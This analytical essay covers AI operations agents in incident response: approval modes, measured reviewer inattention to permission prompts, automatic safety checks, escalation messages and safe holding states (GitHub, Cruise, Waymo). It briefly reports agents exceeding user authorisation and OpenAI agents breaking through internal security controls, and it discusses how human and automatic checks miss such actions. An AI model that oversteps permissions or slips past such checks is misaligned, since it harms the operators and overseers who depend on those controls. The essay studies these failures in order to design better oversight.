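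The agent's permissions determine which resources it can reach, and its run mode determines whether it has to ask before acting. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which an administrator approves or denies each proposed change, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports.

| What the agent wants to do | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Change Azure infrastructure, for example by restarting a program | Asks an administrator | Acts at once |
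| Send an e-mail, post to a chat or query an outside data source | Acts at once | Acts at once |
| Change a resource it has no permission to change | Asks an administrator for one-time access | Asks an administrator for one-time access |

Owners can add rules for particular tools, including the ones in the second row. Without such rules, Review mode requires approval based on whether an action affects Azure's infrastructure, not whether it can be reversed. It therefore holds a restart that would interrupt a program for 30 to 60 seconds but lets the agent send an e-mail that nobody can recall.

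The defaults are also easy to misread. A new agent starts in Review mode, which Microsoft recommends for production incidents, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. A team that wants a person to approve production repairs has to check that setting in every plan.

Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where the team always approves the agent's proposal. This is sensible if reviewers read what they approve. Suppose one in ten of the agent's proposals is wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong ones has only a 15% chance of approving 20 proposals in a row, so 20 straight approvals would be good evidence that the agent is wrong less than one time in ten. A reviewer who catches 14% of them has a 75% chance of approving all 20, so the approvals would be very weak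 evidence. The team would learn more by recording whether each approved repair worked.

Microsoft also argues against asking for approval too often. It keeps human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but says that if every meaningful action needs approval, the human is still running the system "one click at a time". In a Microsoft demonstration from February 2026, a web application couldn't reach its database because someone had disabled public access to the database server. The agent proposed turning public access back on, with a firewall rule, and the human contributed "just approval clicks". In a real company, a security team may have turned public access off, so approval is a useful check only if the person asks who made the change and why.

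### Do people check what they approve?

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked users for approval before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

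A high approval rate limits how many mistakes a reviewer can catch, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. Suppose a reviewer approves 93 of 100 proposals, and 15 of the 100 are wrong. Even if all seven rejected proposals are wrong, the other eight wrong ones, more than half, get through. With a 97% approval rate, at least 12 of the 15 get through. A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals can catch every mistake only if the agent is wrong at most 3% of the time, and few diagnostic agents are that accurate.

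Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to measure how many mistakes people catch. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check built on a language model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

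Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is a sign of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because nearly all of them turn out not to matter. But testers missed five in six even at the start, before they'd had much time to tire. Some may have read the command and assumed the agent was right, which psychologists call automation bias. The experiment can't separate the two causes, which need different fixes. Asking less often should reduce fatigue, while automation bias calls for prompts that give the reader a reason to doubt the agent.

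On-call engineers might do better than these testers, who had no systems of their own at risk. They might also do worse, because a repair based on a wrong diagnosis often looks ordinary, whereas a dangerous command can look dangerous. For example, an engineer can't tell from the command "restart the database" that the database is healthy. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted to make the default, but the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain the result.

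Adding an inattentive person to the automatic check would have achieved little, because the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the sample leaves out unflagged sessions.

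The automatic check looks for actions that are destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. It doesn't test whether the diagnosis is right, so it would probably allow a permitted restart of the wrong server. It also isn't reliable enough to be the only barrier. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

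LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software, describes using one agent to investigate an alert and write a repair plan, and a second to check the first one's work. The second agent compares the evidence and the plan with the original alert, then approves the plan, rewrites it or passes the case to a person. This tests the diagnosis, but two agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

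### How habits change with experience

Users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that turns them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything itself about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

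Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked (32% of cases), which suggests that they were following the work.

This kind of supervision suits a programmer who is watching a long task. It works less well during an outage, because the on-call engineer may be asleep and a single command can finish in seconds. An engineer can interrupt a rollback that goes out one server at a time, but a deletion has to be checked before it runs.

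People pay far more attention to some requests than to others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans will have been turned down over preferences, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch errors, but it does show that the same users don't approve everything by reflex. A possible reason for the difference is that plans cover what to do, which users are more likely to have opinions about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session, people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

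An operations agent could use this by asking for one decision per incident, about the repair as a whole, instead of one per command.

### What an approval is worth in the shop

Suppose again that the shop's agent has a diagnosis that is 70% likely to be right, and that an engineer working alone would take 30 minutes to end the outage, including ten to log in. If the agent has prepared a repair, the engineer can log in, spend two minutes reading the proposal, and approve a repair that takes five. A correct proposal therefore ends the outage after 17 minutes, saving 13. If the proposal is wrong and the engineer rejects it, the two minutes spent reading it are wasted.

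| Average result compared with escalating at once | Rollback | Emptying the order queue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | saves 16 minutes | loses 56 minutes |
| Approval by someone who catches every mistake | saves 8.5 minutes | saves 8.5 minutes |
| Approval by someone who catches 13.6% of mistakes | saves 7 minutes | loses 55 minutes |

For the rollback, even a perfect reviewer makes things worse, because waiting for approval uses up more time than the avoided mistakes would have wasted. For the queue, a perfect reviewer turns a harmful repair into a useful one, while a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers makes almost no difference. To break even on the queue, the engineer would have to catch about 88% of the wrong proposals. (The table assumes that nobody rejects a correct one.)

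A team that requires approval for everything slows down safe repairs and may also tire its reviewers, making them less attentive to dangerous ones. The team can use Anthropic's method to measure reviewers' attention by occasionally slipping a bad proposal into a drill and counting how many people approve it.

### What to put in an escalation

In Microsoft's example of an approval request, the agent attributes a program's slowness to high memory use, proposes restarting the program, and warns of brief downtime. The engineer can click Approve or Deny. The request includes the agent's diagnosis but nothing to check it against. Almost the only way to evaluate the request is to repeat the investigation, which for an engineer on call at three in the morning is much harder than clicking Approve.

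A useful approval request gives the reader what they need to refuse it. If the shop's agent wanted to empty the order queue, it could send the following message.

| Part | What the agent sends at 14:12 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The queue has grown from 200 orders to 9,000 since 14:06. Of 200 sampled orders, 180 are exact copies of earlier ones and 20 are not. |
| Rejected alternatives | The card processor is responding at normal speed. The number of visitors hasn't risen. |
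| Expected effect | Failed checkouts will fall below 5% within two minutes. |
| Undo plan | None, once the orders are gone. |
| Deadline | At 14:25 the agent will stop taking payments and store new orders, unless someone has replied. |

The 20 orders that aren't copies are a good reason to refuse, and a request that said only "queue full of duplicates" would have left them out. The undo line is just as useful, because having to write "none" should prompt the agent to look for a repair it can undo, such as moving the orders to a file instead of deleting them. Moving them takes about as long, and a mistake would then take minutes to fix instead of four hours.

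When the agent lists the explanations it rejected, the engineer knows where not to look and can also see what the agent never considered, which may be more valuable. In the Kiro case, the brief left the engineer to choose between two causes. A week earlier, the agent had found that 96.5% of the errors from another model came from two of the isolated groups of servers that run Kiro. This ruled out the obvious explanation, a general shortage of capacity.

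Putting the evidence before the conclusion may also help. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The check was worse at catching actions that overstepped when it was shown the explanations and tool results. That test was of a language model, not people, but it is another reason to put the evidence first. The message should also be short. The Kiro team's agent used to post all its working in threads that customers could see, but now posts one short message there and puts the details in a separate log.

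One reason an approval request needs a deadline is that the situation can change before the engineer responds. By the time the engineer approves the repair at 14:40, the queue may be full of real orders. If much time has passed, the agent should check the evidence again. A guide from the software company Glean describes an approval step that names who may approve and when the request expires.

The other reason is that nobody might answer. Each request therefore needs a default that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If no one replies about the rollback, the agent can go ahead, since the rollback is worth trying without approval. If no one replies about the queue, the agent must not treat silence as consent and should do something safer instead. Defaults matter most when many requests arrive at once, as they did when a backlog of help requests from Waymo's driverless cars built up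 in San Francisco.

### Should the agent or the engineer respond first?

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that agents should take every alert and page a human only for a genuinely new problem, after assembling the evidence. Companies have always set their alarms to protect engineers' attention, so the alarms miss weak signals such as a queue slightly longer than usual. An agent could investigate all of these and catch some outages before they start. Tane is building a company on this idea, but others have also begun to work this way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder for failures in the pipeline that tests and releases Anthropic's software.

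The weak point is that the agent has to recognise when a problem is new. An unfamiliar fault can look like a familiar one, as the lost caches at Anthropic looked like a surge in demand, and then the agent has no reason to page anyone. Tane suggests testing an agent for two weeks on the team's noisiest alert and counting how often the engineers reached a conclusion the agent didn't. But if 98 of 100 such alerts are harmless, an agent that always answered "false alarm" would match the engineers 98 times. The test is a good way to check whether an agent can take over routine alerts. To learn whether it notices new problems, a team would have to test it on problems that are new to it, for example by replaying the team's worst past outages with the relevant notes removed.

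An agent that can easily investigate many readings can also page engineers too often. If it examines 10,000 odd readings a day and wrongly escalates one harmless reading in a hundred, the engineers get about 100 false alarms daily. Tane's claim that a code change is the only valid result of an investigation is too strong. If the card processor is down, the shop has no code to fix and should switch to the second processor.

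Hochstein replied the next day, agreeing that agents will handle many incidents successfully. But he expects that they will eventually meet a complex incident they can't resolve, and he doubts that they will page someone when they do. He thinks they will try a repair that makes things worse, and then try again. The people who finally join will face a problem that was already too hard for the agents and has since been altered by failed repairs, and they may have to fight agents that are still making changes. He thinks better models won't necessarily help, because their behaviour may become harder for people to predict. As an example of behaviour no reasonable colleague would show, he points to OpenAI's agents, which broke through internal security controls to get their work done.

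The best reply is that an agent can make a series of failed repairs only if it has permission to keep acting. Kiro's triage agent is also a first responder, but it can't make repairs. Tane and Hochstein disagree less about who should investigate first than about who should be allowed to change the system before a person has looked at it. People also make incidents worse, as Knight Capital's engineers did, so an agent should be compared with a tired engineer rather than a perfect one.

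A few limits would remove much of the danger from agents that can act. The agent could page someone at once if the incident is severe or doesn't resemble past ones, and otherwise after its first failed repair. Similarly, after Anthropic's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask. Engineers also need one switch that removes the agent's write access, and the surrounding program should record the agent's actions, since the agent's own account may be wrong. These limits don't fully answer Hochstein. A first repair can do great harm by itself, and an agent that mistakes a new kind of incident for a familiar one will page too late. Both risks are reasons to keep the first automatic repair small.

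### Losing practice

If the limits work and agents resolve nine incidents in ten, Kalache (2026) warns in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers will be less able to deal with the tenth. Engineers learn how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Kalache cites. Automation takes away everyday practice but leaves operators responsible for the abnormal cases, so they need more training than before.

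Engineers can lose many chances to lead incidents. In a team of six that handles 120 incidents a year, each engineer leads about 20. If an agent handles 90% of the incidents, each engineer leads only two, and those are the hardest.

Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while the time to resolve complex ones rises sharply. A team that watches only the average would miss that rise. Suppose that 95 of 100 incidents used to take 40 minutes and now take 10, while the other five went from two hours each to five hours. The average would still fall from 44 minutes to about 25.

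No one seems to have measured such a decline among on-call engineers yet. The nearest evidence is on how much a user's knowledge helps when an agent gets stuck. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, those that ran into errors or failed tests ended in verified success 4% of the time when the user was a novice at the task and 15% when the user was an expert. The rate of at least partial success was 60% for novices and about 80% for everyone at intermediate level or above. A language model judged users' expertise from the transcripts, so users may have looked more expert partly because their sessions recovered. If the same pattern holds for outages, engineers don't all need to be experts, but they do need to stay above novice level.

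Tane fairly replies to Kalache that most alerts teach nobody anything. An engineer who leaves dinner to check four dashboards and finds nothing wrong learns little. Reading an agent's well-evidenced briefs might show engineers more kinds of failure than they would meet on their own. Kalache thinks reading isn't enough, because people learn to repair systems by repairing them, and recommends simulated incidents like the emergencies that airline pilots rehearse. US airline captains must take training or a check every six months. Kalache works for Rootly, which offers such simulations, so the recommendation is also a sales argument, though it follows from advice Bainbridge gave decades before Rootly existed.

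In Kalache's aviation example, the crew of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airline crews already train in simulators, so simulation reduces the risk of such mistakes but doesn't remove it.

Another form of practice takes less effort and also tests the agent. The team could pick one in ten of its minor daytime alerts at random and have an engineer write down a diagnosis before opening the agent's brief. With 250 investigations a month, as at Kiro, and half of them minor and in working hours, that would give about a dozen real cases a month. The engineers would stay in practice, and the team would learn which diagnosis to trust when the two differed.

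## Holding in a safe state: GitHub in 2018, driverless cars in San Francisco

The shop agent asked to empty the order queue and said that if nobody replied by 14:25, it would stop taking payments and store new orders. The shop would then be in a safe holding state, or hold. A hold changes the service so that harm grows more slowly while the agent waits for an engineer, but it doesn't repair the fault.

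### What a hold costs per hour

Suppose the shop normally takes 600 orders an hour and makes $10 on each, and half the customers it turns away come back later. The figures below are invented, but they show how widely the cost of a hold can vary.

| Hold | What happens in the shop | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Customers can browse but can't buy | $3,000 |
| Refusing part of the traffic | The site turns away one buyer in three so that the rest can pay | $1,000 |
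| Storing work for later | The shop accepts orders and charges for them afterwards, and a tenth fall through | $600 |
| Pausing background jobs | Confirmation e-mails and sales reports wait | Almost nothing at first, but 600 e-mails an hour pile up |
| Setting a suspect machine aside | One of the twenty servers gets no customers | Nothing, if the other nineteen can carry the load |
| Keeping the last good configuration | Servers ignore new settings files | Nothing at first, but price changes don't take effect |

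Cloudflare could probably have avoided most of its November 2025 outage if its bot-scoring program had rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one. Websites would have had slightly outdated bot scores instead of error pages.

A hold can also cost more than the fault. If 30% of checkouts fail and half of those customers return, the shop loses $900 an hour, and read-only mode would more than triple that loss. But suppose the affected 180 orders an hour go through with the wrong contents, and each takes $30 of staff time to correct. The fault then costs $5,400 an hour, and storing orders instead would save $4,800 an hour. If checking the stored orders afterwards costs a flat $400, the savings cover it after five minutes.

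The agent may not know whether the fault is garbling orders or only losing them. Storing new orders for 30 minutes saves $2,000 in the first case and wastes $250 in the second, so the hold is worthwhile if the probability of garbling is above 250/2,250, or 11%. Emptying the queue would require much stronger evidence.

### GitHub accepts a day of degraded service

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, faced this choice in 2018. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how a 43-second network break led to 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service. During the break, a program that manages GitHub's databases made the US West Coast copies the main ones. When the link returned, each coast held changes the other lacked. The East Coast had a few seconds' worth, and the West Coast soon had more than half an hour's worth.

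| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | The network breaks for 43 seconds |
| 23:02 | Engineers see that the databases are in an unexpected arrangement |
| 23:07 | They lock the tools that release new software |
| 23:19 | They pause webhooks and Pages builds |
| 22 October, 00:41 | Restoring from backups is under way |
| 11:12 | The main databases are back on the East Coast, but dozens of extra copies are hours out of date |
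| 16:24 | The copies match, and GitHub returns to its original arrangement |
| 16:45 | GitHub is working through the backlog |
| 23:03 | The backlog is clear and the incident ends |

Webhooks are messages GitHub sends to other companies' programs when something happens on the site, such as a code change. Pages builds websites from users' files. Both relied on jobs that kept writing to the databases, so the engineers paused both to protect existing data.

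The engineers kept the West Coast's changes and rebuilt the East Coast databases to include them, because trying to return to the East Coast at once would have put those changes at risk. In the meantime, GitHub's programs ran so slowly with a database across the country that many people couldn't use the site. GitHub describes the strategy as putting "data integrity over site usability and time to recovery".

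Neither the lock on releases nor the pause required a full diagnosis. The engineers locked releases five minutes after they noticed the odd arrangement, before they could have known how it would end. The lock would have helped if a bad release had been the cause, and otherwise it only delayed some new software.

The pause was more disruptive. By the time GitHub lifted it, more than five million webhook events and 80,000 Pages builds were waiting, an average of roughly 290,000 events and 4,600 builds for each of the 17 and a half hours it lasted. Clearing them took another six hours. Although the pause was meant to protect data, about 200,000 webhook messages, or 4% of those waiting, had passed an internal expiry time, and GitHub's system dropped them as soon as processing resumed. Engineers then stopped processing again and extended the limit.

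The pause also hindered the response. GitHub used Pages for its blog, so staff struggled to publish an explanation of the outage, and the post appeared almost nine hours after the outage began. Before using a hold, a team should check whether the hold would disable anything responders need.

GitHub's choice still looks right. It lost no user data, although staff were still reconciling a few seconds of changes by hand when it published the analysis. One of its busiest groups of databases had 954 such changes. Even if those accumulated over the full 43 seconds, half an hour at that rate would have produced about 40,000 changes in that group alone. GitHub doesn't estimate how much the day of poor service harmed its users, so nobody can compare the two losses exactly. But users could eventually catch up on delayed work, while many could not have recreated lost changes.

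A much shorter hold at the start might have avoided the whole problem. If the databases had refused changes for two minutes before moving, the link would have come back first. But every network break would then cause up to two minutes of outage. Counting a degraded minute as a tenth of a full one, GitHub's 24 hours of degraded service were equivalent to about 145 minutes of full outage. If every unnecessary move went as badly, the pause would be worthwhile even if only one break in 70 ended by itself within two minutes. GitHub responded by stopping the program from moving main databases between regions.

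### A Cruise car pulls over

GitHub's engineers could choose ways of holding that were safe whatever had gone wrong. But a driverless car may have only a fraction of a second to choose between two ways of holding, and the right choice can depend on what has happened.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then drove forward about 20 feet to pull over, dragging her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

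Cruise's cars had two main responses to a collision, which were to stay in place or to pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and chose the response for a side impact, which was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept it as a place to stop.

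Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), a specialist in driverless car safety, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that such a stop need not be the least risky option. According to Koopman's timeline, compiled from the investigation, the car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

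The Cruise car could have stayed still until remote staff, who were only seconds away, had looked at the scene, and then pulled over. Waiting half a minute for them would have prevented the dragging, and after a minor scrape it would have blocked the lane only briefly. Moving a car out of traffic after a scrape does make sense, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. Cruise had also been heavily criticized for stranded cars that blocked streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

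A cruder check eventually stopped the car, 8.8 seconds after the impact. As the woman's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a sign of degraded driving ability. Without this check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The check worked without identifying the pedestrian because it only had to detect that the car wasn't moving as it should. An operations agent could use a similar check, and stop any action as soon as its effects differ sharply from what the agent predicted.

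Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and issued an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so the chance that the flaw would have caused such a collision by then was between about 5% and 40%. A team can't rely on experience to find a flaw that so rarely causes harm, so it has to list what might be wrong when a system enters the hold and work out what the hold would do in each case.

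### Waymo's cars wait for an answer

The Cruise car should have stayed still and requested human help. Two years later, hundreds of cars did this during a blackout and blocked streets across San Francisco.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo describes how its driverless taxis responded. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but they sent requests faster than staff could answer, and some waited at intersections.

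The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area that day and there were 1,593 stoppages. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). For comparison, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February (Waymo, 2026).

A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 400 cars are on the road and staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Staff can just keep up if each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. If the cars send requests twice as often, the queue grows until 200 cars are stopped, each waiting ten minutes for an answer. Adding staff helps, but staff who answer that many routine requests may stop looking closely at them, as people do with approval prompts.

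SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the waiting Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent up to 53 minutes on hold, so the people best placed to report which cars were in the way had trouble getting through. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Staff who answered requests one car at a time could therefore tell a car to go when its way was blocked.

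Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waiting a few seconds for advice is sensible when one car meets a broken light, but the rule works only if the problem is local, so that few other cars ask at the same time. Relying on the rule therefore meant diagnosing the problem as local, which was wrong in a citywide blackout.

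Waymo suspended the service only after the streets had jammed. It then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This was a better way to hold because parked cars don't need answers, and returning in waves kept the cars from all joining traffic at once.

Waymo has since changed how its cars handle a blackout. Wang reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it could now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact remote staff. This should prevent the same queue, though a mistaken instruction would now affect every car. Waymo declined to say at the hearing how many cars there are for each remote operator or when it would add capacity, so outsiders can't judge how it would cope with a surge of requests with another cause.

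Two later events suggest that the timing of a hold also matters. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars that got stuck in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of power, so they could no longer move out of the way and needed towing. In November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got stuck on wet streets, but a smaller fleet leaves fewer cars to rescue.

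The same problem can arise with servers. Suppose an agent takes any of the shop's twenty servers out of service when it becomes slow. This works well if one server has a bad disk, but if the database they all share is slow, the agent will remove all twenty and take the shop offline. A limit of two would prevent this, and a third slow server would be a reason to look for a shared cause.

### Designing a hold for the shop

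A good holding state is safe under every hypothesis the agent is still considering, easy to leave, limited in time, and tolerable if many units enter it at once. The shop's plan to store orders and charge for them later needs some improvement on all four points.

Storing orders is safe if the cause is the new release, the card processor or a backlog of duplicates. If the database is at fault, the stored orders may be corrupted too. Writing them to a separate file would be safe in all four cases. The agent only has to decide whether any of the hypotheses would make the hold dangerous, not which one is most likely.

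Leaving the hold takes time because new orders keep arriving while the shop processes the old ones. Ten orders arrive each minute, so if the checkout can process 20 a minute, every hour in the hold adds an hour of catching up. GitHub caught up faster because, assuming a steady flow, it cleared its backlog nearly four times as fast as events normally arrived. The shop should therefore measure its spare capacity before it needs the hold.

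More stored orders also fall through over time, as items sell out and customers buy elsewhere. Once half of the new orders are falling through, storing them costs $3,000 an hour, as much as read-only mode, which at least avoids accepting orders the shop can't fill. The agent could switch to read-only mode at that point, or at a fixed deadline if it can't measure how many orders are falling through.

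If the card processor is the cause, thousands of other shops may be storing orders too. When it recovers, they could all submit their backlogs in the same minute and overload it again, much as retries overloaded the restarted servers at Exchange Online. Each shop should wait a random time before it starts submitting, then release its orders slowly.

The agent also needs a test for when to end the hold. GitHub (2025) reports that in October 2025 a network device returned to service before its repairs were complete, and up to 7.3% of requests from programs that use GitHub then failed. In the shop, the agent could process 20 stored orders, compare the results with the card processor's records, and release the rest only if all 20 match.

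### Giving an agent the option

No published operations agent from 2025 or 2026 seems to treat a hold as a separate action. The agent trained by Dai and colleagues can wait for evidence, but the service keeps failing while it waits. Microsoft's CoreSec blocks automatic repairs when evidence is missing, but this doesn't limit the harm from the fault. Where a hold already exists, owners could fairly easily give the agent a tool that switches it on, with a time limit that the surrounding program enforces.

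A hold also changes which repairs are worth trying. Suppose that storing orders cuts the harm per minute to a ninth, as it does when the fault garbles orders. A correct repair then prevents only a ninth as much harm, but if the agent wrongly empties the old queue, the shop still loses four hours while staff rebuild the orders. The threshold for emptying the queue therefore rises from 91% to 99%. The threshold for the rollback stays at 17%, because a mistaken rollback only wastes time, and the hold reduces the harm during that time by the same proportion. An agent that is 70% sure of either diagnosis can store new orders, try the rollback, and leave the queue for the engineer.
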